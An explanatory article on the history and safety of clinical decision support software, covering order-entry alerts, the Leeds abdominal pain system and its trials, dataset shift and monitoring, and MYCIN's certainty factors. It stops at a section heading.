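# Clinical decision support from the 1970s to today: why the safety of medical AI lagged behind its capability

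## What is clinical decision support, and when is it safety-critical?

Clinical decision support is software that uses data about a patient to give a clinician advice, a warning or a prediction. Hospitals and family practices use it to check prescriptions, suggest diagnoses, prompt for overdue vaccinations and estimate the chance that a patient will get worse. *An overview of clinical decision support systems* (Sutton, Pincock and colleagues, 2020) traces the computer versions to the 1970s, when they were slow to use, poorly connected to other hospital systems and often confined to universities. Many are now part of the electronic patient record, and a doctor may use several in a morning without thinking of them as a separate technology.

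The clinician still makes the decision. *Where Does Responsibility Lie?*, a legal analysis of flawed decision support systems, describes such systems as designed to support decisions without dictating them or carrying them out. Doctors are legally expected to use their own judgement whatever the system shows. Much of the argument about safety is about how much this protects the patient.

### One prescription, from data to decision

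Suppose a doctor prescribes digoxin for an 80-year-old woman who weighs 50 kg and has an irregular heartbeat. The doctor enters the prescription in an order-entry system, the software clinicians use for prescriptions and test requests. Digoxin is an old heart drug that becomes more dangerous when potassium in the blood is low. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, gives as an example software that flags a low potassium level in response to a digoxin prescription.

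The new order triggers the check. The software retrieves the patient's latest potassium result, say 3.1 mmol/L, and applies a rule from its knowledge base, the store of medical rules, probabilities or guidelines from which a system draws its advice:

IF the new drug is digoxin AND the latest potassium is below 3.5 mmol/L, THEN show a warning.

Both conditions hold, so a box appears with the result and the reason for the warning. The doctor can correct the potassium first, choose another drug, or override the warning. Sutton and colleagues divide such a system into a base of rules or models and data, an "inference engine" that applies them to the patient, and a communication mechanism, which here is the box.

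Any of these can fail without the doctor noticing. If the potassium result never reached the electronic record, the second condition has nothing to test. Unless the designers planned for missing data, the doctor sees no box, just as she would if the potassium were normal. A similar problem affected a system meant to get patients vaccinated after their spleens were removed. The alert depended on the "problem list" in the record, but Sutton and colleagues report that 71% of patients whose records contained the word "splenectomy" did not have it on that list.

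### Kinds of system, and when they arrived

Some of the first systems calculated probabilities. Their designers counted how often each symptom accompanied each disease in past patients, and the program combined those frequencies into a probability for each diagnosis in a new patient. The Leeds abdominal pain system is the classic example, and *Clinical Decision Support in Ambulatory Care* places it among the earliest diagnostic systems.

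An expert system reasons from knowledge that people have written down, usually as if-then rules. One of the oldest is PUFF, which interprets lung function tests. According to Coiera's textbook chapter *Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2003), PUFF entered routine use at a San Francisco hospital in 1977, and its commercial version went to hundreds of sites. Laboratory work suited this kind of program because the task was narrow, the data were already available, and the doctor on the ward simply received a report with an interpretation printed on it.

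Reminders and order-entry warnings often use the same if-then logic in very small pieces, attached to work clinicians already do. A reminder system might list the immunisations due for each patient on the day's clinic schedule. The digoxin box is a typical warning. Sutton and colleagues count drug-safety alerts among the most widespread forms of decision support, and cite an estimate that up to 65% of hospital inpatients are exposed to at least one potentially harmful drug combination. The drawback is alert fatigue, the habit of ignoring warnings because most are unhelpful.

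A learned model gets its behaviour from being fitted to data instead of from written rules. *Artificial intelligence in health care* (Habli, Lawton and Porter, 2020) discusses the AI Clinician, which researchers at Imperial College London developed for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. For each four-hour window, it uses 48 features from the patient's record to recommend broad dose bands for intravenous fluids and for drugs that raise blood pressure. Its developers trained it on old records, aiming to avoid deaths. When the paper was written, the system was still being evaluated and no one was following its advice.

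*Emerging Safety Issues in Artificial Intelligence* (Challen, 2019) contrasts expert-written rules, which have a known origin, with learned models, which become less accurate when their training data do not represent the patient being treated. Dataset shift is the general name for a difference between the patients or records a system was built on and those it is used on. A different age mix or even a different make of scanner can cause it.

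Large language models, such as ChatGPT, are trained on large amounts of text and answer in free text. A doctor can describe a case in ordinary sentences and get back a list of possible diagnoses with reasons. PUFF took in a fixed set of measurements and did one job, but a language model accepts almost any question, so it is much harder to list in advance what could go wrong.

A program can be both learned and rule-based. Coiera's chapter mentions KARDIO, a 1980s project in which machine learning produced the knowledge for a rule-based system that interpreted heart tracings.

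Some dates, to place what follows:

- Early 1970s: F. T. de Dombal's group builds the Leeds system. At Stanford, work begins on MYCIN, an expert system that recommends antibiotics.
- 1977: PUFF goes into routine use.
- 1980: HELP, a hospital information system with alerts built into it, begins operation.
- 1987: Barnett and colleagues describe DXplain, a Massachusetts General Hospital program that ranks possible diagnoses.
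- 2002: Fox and Thomson (2002), in *Clinical decision support systems*, argue that developers have cared more about efficacy than about safety.
- 2013: An estimated 41% of US hospitals with electronic records also have decision support, according to Sutton and colleagues.
- December 2016: The 21st Century Cures Act takes some decision support out of the US legal definition of a medical device, as FDA records.
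- June 2018: The current English standard for manufacturers, DCB0129, appears as NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management* (2018).
- 2022: The FDA issues final guidance on which systems count as devices. In November OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- January 2026: The FDA replaces its 2022 guidance on the 6th, as the law firm Covington reports in Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), and issues a further version on the 29th.
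- September 2026: A consultation on revising DCB0129 and its companion standard DCB0160 closes on the 11th.

Learned models were little used in clinical practice for most of this period. Coiera called their use experimental in 2003, and Sutton and colleagues still found no widespread implementation in 2020.

### How reliable software can be unsafe

In this field, harm means injury, death or a worse course of illness, including harm from missing a needed treatment. A hazard is a situation that could lead to harm, such as when a patient is prescribed digoxin and has low potassium, but nobody is aware of both. Risk combines the severity of the possible harm with its likelihood, so a rare event can still carry a serious risk if it is often fatal. NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?* describes the basic exercise as going through each function of a product and asking "what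 if". The assessors then log the hazards and consider how to prevent or reduce each one.

Quality is how well the software and its medical content have been built, tested and maintained. Reliability is narrower and means that the software does what its specification requires every time. Fort Hays State University's *CSCI 441*, a set of course notes based on Ian Sommerville's textbook *Software Engineering*, distinguishes reliability from safety, which means avoiding damage whether or not the system meets its specification.

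The same patient shows the difference. The kidneys clear most digoxin from the body, so the dose should depend on how well they filter. Suppose the hospital's software estimates this with the Cockcroft–Gault formula, a standard equation, here in its form for women:

clearance (mL/min) = (140 − age) × weight in kg × 0.85 ÷ (72 × blood creatinine in mg/dL)

Healthy kidneys remove creatinine, a waste product, so a low level normally means the kidneys are working well. Her level is 0.6, and the formula gives 60 × 50 × 0.85 ÷ 43.2, or about 59. Suppose also that the hospital's rule is to give a full dose above 50 and half a dose below. The software therefore recommends the full dose.

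But creatinine comes from muscle, and this woman's level is low because she has lost much of her muscle during months in bed. If her true clearance is 30, the software has recommended twice the dose that its own rule assigns to that clearance. The laboratory result and the arithmetic were correct, and the program would pass any test against its specification, which did not cover patients with very little muscle.

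Fox and Thomson point out that a high-quality system working exactly as intended can still give bad clinical advice, for instance when a patient has an unusual combination of conditions or a hospital lacks some resource. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson argues in *Communications of the ACM* that virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements. Of the hundreds she has seen over 40 years, she says, none came from faulty coding of requirements that were correct, complete and safe. This is one expert's experience, and her examples come mainly from engineering fields such as aerospace, so the proportion may be different in medicine, but the same mechanism surely applies. Her example of the Ariane rockets resembles that of the digoxin dose, because navigation software that was safe in Ariane 4 led to the loss of an Ariane 5 when engineers reused it there.

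Learned models can have the same problem. The AI Clinician works from electronic records, which do not capture the fluid a patient loses through the skin and breath. Habli and colleagues point out that it could therefore recommend more fluid when a clinician at the bedside can see that the patient already has too much. They describe this as a foreseeable hazard, not a recorded accident.

Leveson concludes that safety is a property of a whole system and that nobody can establish it for the software alone. In a hospital, that system includes the patient record, ward staffing and the doctor who reads the advice.

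### When advice is safety-critical although a clinician decides

Some systems give little cause for worry because a doctor uses them like a textbook, makes every decision herself, and will usually catch their mistakes. The digoxin warning, for example, shows the potassium result that triggered it, so a doctor can judge in seconds whether it applies. A mistaken warning of this sort mostly just irritates her for a moment.

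The case is weaker when advice is hard to check. Habli and colleagues argue that the clinician must either work out her own answer, in which case the system adds little, or accept the advice blindly. This seems too strong as a general claim, because checking an answer is often much quicker than producing one. But it does apply to a system like the AI Clinician, whose recommendations draw on 48 features and which neither its users nor its designers can fully explain.

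Shortage of time has a similar effect, even for simple software. Under the FDA guidance, a program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test can fall outside the agency's active oversight. The same program stays within that oversight if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours. Elsewhere, the guidance says that a clinician facing a time-sensitive decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation.

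Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's advice, or the absence of a warning, without enough checking. The FDA distinguishes errors of commission, in which a clinician follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which she fails to act because nothing prompted her. Challen cites a study by Tsai and colleagues in which computer readings of heart tracings influenced clinicians even when the readings were wrong. Errors of omission are harder to notice. A doctor who has grown used to the digoxin box may stop looking up the patient's potassium level herself. If she does, a broken link to the laboratory matters far more than it did in the system's first week, when she still checked.

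Advice is safety-critical when a wrong or missing recommendation could seriously harm the patient and the clinician cannot be counted on to catch the error. This depends on the setting as much as on the program, and a system can become safety-critical as its users change their habits.

### Capability, clinical benefit and safety management

People often confuse a system's capability, clinical benefit and safety management. Capability is accuracy in tests, such as the share of recorded cases in which a program names the right diagnosis. Clinical benefit is better care when the system is used. Researchers may assess it with process measures (what clinicians do, such as whether they follow a guideline) or with patient outcomes such as death and complications. Safety management is the control of hazards.

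High capability does not guarantee benefit. Challen describes a learned model that beat clinicians at classifying skin disease on test cases but missed more of the malignant disease. A single accuracy score can count a missed cancer and a false alarm over a harmless mole as equal mistakes, even though they are not equal to patients. Coiera, Westbrook and Wyatt (2006), in *The Safety and Quality of Decision Support Systems*, argue that a system's effectiveness cannot be judged from the software's performance and usability alone, because it also depends on how clinicians who are busy or short of resources work with it.

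Evidence that a system is beneficial does not show that anyone is controlling its hazards. Suppose a prescribing system prevents fifty serious mistakes a year and causes five new ones. A trial could well find, correctly, that it improves care. Active safety management tries to prevent those five by finding hazards, designing against them, and watching for them and acting on them while the system is in use. Its tools include HAZOP (a hazard and operability study, a structured search for what could go wrong) and the safety case, a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The usual target is to make risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), since no amount of money would bring it to zero.

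Fox and Thomson complained in 2002 that developers focused more on measurable improvements in outcomes (efficacy) than on the potential for harmful side-effects (safety). Fox groups these side-effects into three kinds. The first is error, meaning wrong advice or a missing warning for a particular patient. The second is inappropriate practice, in which a system steers many patients towards care that the evidence does not support or that serves somebody else's interest. This can begin unintentionally, because research often shows that past practices were useless or dangerous, but the old rule stays in the knowledge base until someone removes it.

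The last risk is deskilling, in which clinicians lose a skill because a machine now does the task. In 2019, Challen found only limited evidence of this, and thought it clearer that people who train with decision support never learn to work without it. Either problem would make the first two risks worse, because clinicians are supposed to use their own judgement to catch bad advice.

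## What did the Leeds abdominal pain system achieve, and what made it work?

The Leeds system estimated the cause of acute abdominal pain, meaning pain that began within the past week. About half of the patients who reach a British hospital with such pain have non-specific abdominal pain, which usually goes away without anyone finding a cause. About a quarter have appendicitis and need an operation soon. *Systematic reviews of clinical decision tools for acute abdominal pain* (Liu, Wyatt and colleagues, 2006) gives a death rate of 1.7% if the appendix has perforated (burst) and 0.3% if it has not. But a surgeon who operates on every doubtful case will perform many negative laparotomies, in which the surgeon opens the abdomen and finds nothing that needed surgery.

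F. T. de Dombal's group chose abdominal pain because, as Hasman explains in *Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain*, it was common, it had few likely causes, and an operation usually showed what the patient had.

### From a paper form to a list of diagnoses

The doctor questioned and examined the patient and filled in a structured form. It covered the same items every time, including where the pain started, where it was now, what made it worse, and whether the abdomen was tender. Liu and colleagues count 36 items. De Dombal's group had checked beforehand how consistently clinicians interpreted each candidate item and, according to Hasman, dropped those they interpreted inconsistently.

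An assistant then typed in the answers. *Computer-aided Diagnosis* (Horrocks, McCann and colleagues, 1972) describes a terminal in the surgical department linked to a KDF9 mainframe. The computer weighed 4.7 tonnes and could take 20 minutes to produce a diagnosis, according to *Déjà vu in healthcare AI* (Wong, Evans and colleagues, 2026), an editorial on the system's history.

For each of seven diseases, the program's table held a prior probability (the disease's share of past patients) and a likelihood for each finding (the share of patients with that disease who have the finding). These numbers came from the records of real patients. Asking experienced doctors to estimate them would have been much less work. *Computer-Assisted Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain using "Estimates" Provided by Clinicians* (Leaper, Horrocks and colleagues, 1972) compared the two methods on 472 new patients. With a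 table built from 600 real patients, the program was significantly more effective than unaided clinicians. Hasman reports that its performance dropped significantly when it used estimates from six clinicians instead.

Bayes' rule turns the table into a diagnosis. For each disease, the program multiplies the prior by the likelihood of every finding the patient has. It then divides by the total for all the diseases, so that the results add up to 1:

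P(disease | findings) = (prior × likelihood of finding 1 × likelihood of finding 2 × …) ÷ (sum of the same product over all diseases)

This multiplication treats the findings as independent within each disease. For example, it assumes that appendicitis patients with a tender abdomen are no more likely to feel sick than those without one. Real findings tend to occur together, but assuming independence keeps the table small enough to fill. If all 36 items were yes-or-no questions, there would be 2³⁶ possible combinations, or about 69 billion, too many to estimate a frequency for each from 600 patients. With independence, the table needs only 36 likelihoods per disease.

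The program then displayed the probabilities to the doctor.

### A worked example, and what happens when the hospital changes

The numbers in this example are all invented, and it has three diseases instead of seven. The patient has pain in the lower right abdomen and guarding, meaning the muscles tense when the doctor presses.

| Disease | Prior | Likelihood of right lower pain | Likelihood of guarding | Product | Probability |
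|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appendicitis | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.1260 | 90% |
| Non-specific pain | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0120 | 9% |
| Cholecystitis (inflamed gallbladder) | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.0015 | 1% |

Before the examination, non-specific pain is twice as likely as appendicitis. But it rarely produces both findings, so the probability of appendicitis rises to 0.1260 ÷ 0.1395, or about 90%.

Suppose a second hospital installs the same program, but its doctors record guarding in 40% of patients with non-specific pain instead of 10%, perhaps because they press harder or use the word for any flinch. At this hospital, the product for non-specific pain should be 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.4, or 0.048. The total becomes 0.1755, and the true probability of appendicitis is about 72%. The program still uses the old table, so it displays 90%, with no error message. If surgeons operate on 100 patients with these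 two findings, about 28 will not have appendicitis, instead of the 10 they would expect from the displayed figure. This is a simple example of dataset shift.

Assuming that findings are independent can cause errors even at the first hospital. Suppose the form also includes rebound tenderness (pain when the doctor stops pressing on the abdomen), and that patients have it exactly when they have guarding. The second finding adds no information, but the program multiplies by 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 again, and the probability of appendicitis rises from 90% to 98%.

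Such double counting makes the program overconfident, but it may affect its choice of leading diagnosis less. CLRC, a machine-learning group at Royal Holloway, University of London, tested several methods on data from 6,387 patients with abdominal pain in Edinburgh. A simple Bayes method was right in 74% of cases, close to the consultants' 76%, while a more elaborate method from the same group was right in 65%.

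### The trials at Leeds

In 1971 de Dombal's group followed 304 patients on one surgical unit at the General Infirmary in Leeds. The program used the findings that a registrar, a surgeon in training, recorded on first seeing the patient. The researchers did not show its output to the clinical team. The program's leading diagnosis was right in 279 patients, or 91.8%. The most senior clinician to see each patient was right in 242, or 79.6%, despite often seeing the patient some hours later, when the signs had become clearer. Senior clinicians wrongly diagnosed appendicitis in 27 patients with non-specific pain, compared with six for the program.

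The doctors never saw the program's advice, so this trial measured capability and could not show a clinical benefit. A longer series, reported by de Dombal, Leaper and Horrocks in the *British Medical Journal*, came closer to showing one. Across 552 patients, the program was right 91.5% of the time and the senior clinician 81.2%. The series probably includes the first 304 patients, because at the 1971 rate of about 28 a month the unit would have reached 552 by August 1972, when the trial closed.

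The doctors' own diagnoses improved markedly during this trial. The proportion of appendices that perforated before surgery fell from 36% to 4%, and negative laparotomies also fell sharply. After the trial ended, both rose again towards their earlier levels.

The 4% must rest on few patients. The unit had seen about eight cases of appendicitis a month in 1971, so three months would bring about two dozen, and a single perforation among them would be about 4%. The reversal is still striking, because a general improvement in surgery would not have ended when the trial did. De Dombal and his colleagues suggested that the doctors had benefited from constant feedback and from the discipline of having to communicate with a computer.

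*Simplified computer-aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Wilson, Horrocks and colleagues, 1975) reported the same pattern among staff who were new to the system. Over five months, the accuracy of the clinicians' unaided diagnoses rose from 73% to 84%, but it fell back when the researchers withdrew the computer's feedback.

### Eight hospitals and 16,737 patients

Adams, Chan and colleagues (1986), in *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain*, took the system to eight British hospitals. It now ran on small desktop computers such as the Commodore PET, its table drew on 6,000 patients from 13 countries, and most of its users were junior doctors. These are the main results:

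| Measure | Baseline period | Test period |
|---|---|---|
| First doctor's diagnosis correct | 45.6% | 65.3% |
| Appendices perforated before surgery | 23.7% | 11.5% |
| Bad management errors | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Deaths | 1.20% | 0.92% |

A bad management error was a decision that delayed necessary surgery by 24 hours or otherwise put the patient's life at risk. The fall in deaths could easily be due to chance (p = 0.34). A blank diagnosis counted as an error, so some of the gain in accuracy came from doctors who stopped leaving the diagnosis blank. But firm wrong diagnoses also fell, from 44.0% to 31.3%.

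Accounts of the study's design disagree. Wong and colleagues call it one of the first randomised trials of decision support, and say that it was factorial, meaning that it tested the parts of the package in different combinations. The 1986 paper describes something more mixed. Four of the hospitals compared about a year before the computer arrived with two years afterwards. In the other four, the researchers divided 112 doctors into four groups:

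- forms only
- forms and computer
- forms and feedback on the doctor's own performance
- forms, computer and feedback

This second half has a factorial design for the computer and the feedback. However, Adams and colleagues do not mention allocating the doctors at random, and they reject randomising patients as very difficult to organise. Every group had the forms, so their benefit can only be judged against the baseline. Liu and colleagues regard the whole project as, in effect, eight separate studies and consider it inappropriate to report their results as one.

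One hospital may have been an exception. Wellwood, Johannessen and Spiegelhalter (1992), in *How does computer-aided diagnosis improve the management of acute abdominal pain?*, analysed 5,193 patients from a single hospital, almost certainly Whipps Cross in London, where Adams and colleagues had counted 5,194. Liu and colleagues accept this analysis as a randomised trial, with doctors as the unit of randomisation, and it is the only one in their review of how such tools affect care. Doctors with no aid admitted 42.8% of their patients, while the three aided groups admitted between 34.2% and 38.5%. Perforations and negative laparotomies did not clearly differ between the groups.

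But 42.8% is also the admission rate that Adams and colleagues give for Whipps Cross in its baseline period, so the "unaided group" was probably those earlier patients. If so, only the comparison between aids was randomised, and the comparison with no aid was another before-and-after study. That makes it weaker evidence that the system improved care than a randomised comparison would be.

### How much was the computer, and how much the paper?

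In the hospitals that tested the parts separately, forms alone raised the first doctor's accuracy from 45.7% to 56.7%. Forms and the computer together raised it to 64.8%. With feedback as well, every hospital averaged 68% or more. Added in that order, the forms contributed 11 percentage points, the computer 8, and feedback at least 3.

Wong and colleagues report that forms and feedback without the computer worked almost as well as the full system, so the computer would add little once doctors were already learning how their patients had fared. They also write that the Leeds group thought changes such as disciplined data collection had more effect than the computer's advice. Adams and colleagues were more cautious in the 1986 paper. In their regression analysis, forms and computers contributed about equally, and they said only that it would be "facile" to credit the computer with everything.

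A form would help a tired junior doctor by prompting her to ask about previous attacks, appetite and bowel habit when she might otherwise have asked only about the site of the pain. Wellwood and colleagues found that the main benefit at their hospital was that junior doctors in the emergency department recognised non-specific pain early, and so admitted fewer patients.

Graham Sutton's *Computer-Aided Diagnosis* (1989), a review in a surgical journal, criticised the studies for poor design and selective reporting and judged the program less accurate than clinicians. It still accepted that patients did better where the program was introduced. Sutton attributed much of this improvement to structured data collection and some to feedback, and wanted future work to focus on those. Liu and colleagues later calculated that, under their assumptions, a paper checklist would be 100 to 900 times more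 cost-effective than a computer tool.

Many doctors seem to have reached a similar conclusion. The desktop version took about five minutes per patient, which Hasman considers far too long for someone who sees 15 to 20 patients a day. Liu and colleagues report that use at one hospital fell from 64% of cases to 10% as interest faded. In *Computer aided diagnosis of abdominal pain*, Clyma and Lancaster (1993) studied seven health districts in north-west England that had introduced the system on trial in 1987, and found that only two still used it routinely after 12 months.

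### Copenhagen and Scotland

In 1976 researchers at Bispebjerg Hospital in Copenhagen tried the Leeds system on Danish patients. Its accuracy was 65%, compared with 92% in Leeds, as Lilford notes in *A Fascinating and Perceptive Slant on 'Big Data', Machine Learning*.

Lea and Jones give several reasons in a *New England Journal of Medicine* article, quoted in A Country Doctor's *Algorithms May Not Work on Diverse Populations in All Cultures*. Pancreatitis took a different form in the two cities, possibly because people drank differently. Patients also described their pain differently. The Leeds data left out patients with salpingitis (infection of the fallopian tubes) or urinary stones, while the Copenhagen group included them. This last problem is worse than a wrong likelihood, because a disease missing from the table has a probability of zero whatever the findings, and the program divides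 the full 100% among diseases the patient does not have.

De Dombal's group responded by collecting data from more countries. Wong and colleagues report that later international studies, with more than 15,000 patients, found much smaller differences between sites. But more data could not fix a problem Hasman describes, that doctors in different places understood the form's terms differently. Hasman writes that this could make the system dangerous and that clinicians at new sites needed training before using it.

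The program also did not regain its early accuracy. In the 1986 study, its leading diagnosis was right in 68.2% of the cases where doctors used it. Another 1989 paper by Sutton, *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?*, compared it with clinicians on 6,962 cases at three Scottish hospitals. The program was right in 48% to 59% of cases, and the clinicians were right in 65%.

The program's accuracy could also fall over time within one hospital. *Audit of computer-aided diagnosis of abdominal pain in accident and emergency departments* (Stonebridge, Freeland and colleagues, 1992), as described by Wong and colleagues, covered 15 years at a Scottish centre. At first the program outperformed all the clinicians, with 78% of its diagnoses correct. By the end only 55% were correct, below the average for resident doctors, whose accuracy had stayed about the same.

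The obvious explanation is that the mix of patients changed and the system's probability table was not updated. Liu and colleagues cite a 25-year study of emergency surgical admissions in which appendicitis and bowel obstruction became less common between 1974 and 1998, while gallstones, diverticular disease and non-specific pain became more common. Prior probabilities from the early 1970s would have been wrong by 1998 even if each disease still produced the same symptoms and signs at the same rates.

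Susan Clamp, who worked on the original system and co-wrote the 2026 editorial, offers another explanation, based on unpublished observations. Doctors gradually stopped entering the obvious cases, so the program received only the difficult ones. This alone could account for the whole fall in accuracy. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the program is right in 95% of obvious cases and 55% of difficult ones. If 58% of cases are obvious, its accuracy is 78%. If doctors stop entering those cases, its accuracy falls to 55%, even though the program and the town's patients haven't changed.

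The 1986 study supports Clamp's explanation on a small scale. Doctors there had also skipped some patients whose diagnosis they thought obvious, and when the researchers ran those cases through the program, its accuracy rose from 68.2% to over 70%. But harder cases should have lowered the doctors' accuracy too. The explanation can account for the whole gap in Scotland only if the doctors' steady accuracy figure included patients they never entered, or if the doctors were getting better at difficult cases.

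McAdam, Brock and colleagues (1990), in *Twelve years' experience of computer-aided diagnosis in a district general hospital*, followed 5,512 cases at one hospital. Junior doctors' accuracy rose by 10 to 15% in the first years and stayed at that level for a decade, although the staff kept changing. These results are for doctors using forms and a computer, while the Scottish figures are for the program, so both can be true.

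### What continuous monitoring would have caught

Monitoring here means following every patient to a final diagnosis and comparing that diagnosis with the program's output for as long as the program is in use.

Checking the program's diagnoses for the first 50 patients, a number the Leeds unit saw in two months, would have exposed the Copenhagen problem almost at once. If the program had been as accurate there as in Leeds, it would have been right about 46 times, and the count would very rarely have fallen below 40 by chance. At 65% accuracy, it would have been right 32 or 33 times.

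An overall average can hide a problem with one pair of findings, so the invented hospital with too much guarding needs a more specific check. Its staff would have to collect the patients for whom the program displayed about 90% and count how many had appendicitis. If the 90% were accurate, they should find 27 cases among 30 such patients, but they would find about 22, which is enough to make them look at the table.

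A slow decline like the one in Scotland is easier to miss. A fall of 23 points over 15 years averages 1.5 points a year, and in a hospital with 500 cases a year, chance can move accuracy by more than that. Year-to-year comparisons could therefore have missed it. Comparing each year with the accuracy at installation would have worked much better, because if the decline was steady, the gap would have been about six points after four years, too large to put down to chance.

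Accuracy figures alone would not have shown the cause. The hospital also needed to know how many eligible patients the doctors had left out, and how well the doctors and the program did on the same patients. The remedy depends on the cause. If the patients have changed, someone must rebuild the table. If doctors are leaving out the easy cases, a new table may not help much, and users need to know that the advice they see is right only about half the time.

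As with the skin-disease model, a single accuracy score would not have shown which errors were dangerous. Adams and colleagues counted dangerous management errors separately, but they did not report whether the computer's advice had contributed to any of those that remained. A monitoring scheme meant to find hazards would have to review those cases one by one.

At the eight hospitals, researchers followed each patient until discharge or death, and at least two people checked each set of data. Some centres also employed an assistant, usually part-time and at an average cost of £3,000 a year, to follow up cases and tell doctors how their patients had done. The computer cost £2,500, plus £500 a year for maintenance, but a hospital that bought only the computer would have had nobody to notice if its advice got worse.

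## Why did MYCIN perform well in tests and never enter routine use?

MYCIN was an expert system that advised doctors on antibiotics. Edward Shortliffe and his colleagues built it at Stanford University in the 1970s. They asked specialists in infectious disease for rules, whereas the Leeds group had counted findings in past patients. In 1975, MYCIN had about 200 rules for bacteria in the blood. It later grew to about 500, and most of the new rules dealt with meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain.

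A doctor treating meningitis often has to start antibiotics before the laboratory has identified the organism. If the drugs do not cover that organism, the patient may die. Adding more drugs to be safe causes more side effects and can lead to a second infection.

### How MYCIN reached its advice

A consultation started from a goal, such as identifying the organisms the treatment should cover. The program looked up the rules whose "then" part dealt with that goal and tested their conditions. An unknown condition became a new goal, and the program searched for rules that could settle it. If it found none, it prompted the doctor for the answer. Working from the goal back to the data in this way is called backward chaining.

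MYCIN asked doctors questions that needed answers of only one or two words. Its developers chose this format largely because they did not want the program to have to understand a doctor's own description of a patient. The drawback, as they admit in *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, was that a doctor who already knew the crucial fact had to wait until the program asked for it.

A doctor using MYCIN could type WHY to see which goal a question served, or HOW to see the rules that had led to a conclusion. In a 1980 survey by the Stanford group, doctors rated such explanations as the most important requirement for a program that gives medical advice.

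MYCIN then selected drugs to cover the likely organisms. It checked for problems such as allergy and pregnancy, and adjusted the dose for weight and kidney function.

### Adding up uncertain evidence

The specialists rarely spoke in certainties. They said that a finding "suggests" an organism or "lends credence to" it. The developers therefore gave most rules a certainty factor, a number between −1 and 1 for how strongly the conditions support the conclusion or count against it. Here are two invented rules about *Pseudomonas*, a dangerous bacterium that often infects burns:

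- IF the patient has a serious burn, THEN the organism is *Pseudomonas* (0.6).
- IF the patient caught the infection in hospital, THEN the organism is *Pseudomonas* (0.4).

If both apply, the program combines the two factors, X and Y, with the formula X + Y × (1 − X):

0.6 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.76

The first rule leaves a gap of 0.4 below certainty, and the second closes 40% of that gap. A third rule at 0.4 would raise the total to about 0.86. The order of the rules makes no difference, and the total cannot exceed 1. If a condition is uncertain, its rule counts for less. For example, if the certainty that the patient caught the infection in hospital is only 0.5, the second rule's value falls to 0.2 and the total is 0.68.

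MYCIN could reach a wrong conclusion even when each of its rules was medically sound, because of a fault in how it combined them. Until about 1977, the program totalled the evidence for and against an organism separately, then subtracted the second total from the first. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, the Stanford group's account of certainty factors, describes a case in which eight or nine rules support an organism and their total reaches 0.999. One contrary rule at 0.8 cuts this to 0.199. MYCIN treated anything below 0.2 as unknown, so a single rule could cancel all the others. The developers acknowledge that this occasionally produced wrong conclusions. They changed the formula to divide the difference by 1 minus the smaller total, which in this case gives 0.199 ÷ 0.2, or more than 0.99.

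Members of the group saw a similar danger in adding up weak evidence. In 1976 Victor Yu, who was writing the meningitis rules, gave many of them certainty factors between 0.05 and 0.2 so that small clues would add up. William Clancey objected that six small clues might make no sense together. A doctor would ask why this patient had been taking steroids, but the program would just add the numbers. Jan Aikins doubted that a doctor in Boston could add a meningitis rule without disrupting the others.

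### Why 0.76 is not a probability

In the formal definition, the certainty factor for supporting evidence is the share of the remaining doubt that the evidence removes:

certainty factor = (new probability − prior probability) ÷ (1 − prior probability)

A factor of 0.76 therefore means a probability of about 76% if the organism was very unlikely to begin with, but 88% if its prior probability was 50%. Barclay Adams (1976) showed in *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors* that the factors can even rank two diseases in the wrong order. Suppose the evidence raises the probability of one disease from 80% to 90%, and of another from 20% to 80%. Their certainty factors are 0.5 and 0.75, so the less likely disease gets the higher number.

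Adams also showed that most of MYCIN's method was ordinary probability theory with hidden assumptions of independence. These assumptions limit the numbers an expert can consistently choose. For example, if a disease has a prior probability of 1 in 11 and one finding has a factor of 0.7, the factor for a second, independent finding can be at most about 0.04. Nobody told the specialists about these limits when they chose their numbers, and few would have guessed them.

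In practice, most certainty factors departed from the formal definition by mixing how likely an organism was with how bad it would be to miss it. The developers gave *Pseudomonas* extra weight because it often kills and resists most common antibiotics. This is a sensible precaution, but a doctor who sees a factor of 0.76 cannot tell how much of it reflects likelihood and how much reflects danger. Suppose the only effective drug could damage a patient's failing kidneys. To decide whether to use it, the doctor needs to know the chance that the patient has the infection, separate from the harm of leaving it untreated. If she takes 0.76 as that chance and then allows for the harm of not treating, she counts that harm twice.

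MYCIN's certainty factors were also hard to check. When the Leeds program displayed a 90% probability of appendicitis, a hospital could count how many patients given that figure had the disease. A certainty factor of 0.76 did not correspond to an expected proportion of correct conclusions, so staff could check the drugs MYCIN recommended but not the certainty factors behind them.

The exact values of the certainty factors seem to have mattered little for MYCIN's prescriptions. In 1979 Clancey and Greg Cooper reran ten meningitis cases after rounding every factor to a coarser scale. With steps of 0.2, the treatment stayed the same in all ten. When they allowed only 0, 0.5 and 1, the list of suspected organisms changed in nine cases, but the treatment changed in only three, because one drug often covers several organisms. The experiment did not test what happens when a rule is wrong or missing.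 Adams thought MYCIN escaped the method's theoretical problems because its chains of reasoning were short, and warned that the same method could fail in other fields. Shortliffe himself later recommended networks based on probability theory, which he and Heckerman said in *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks* overcame many of the method's limitations.

### The blinded evaluation

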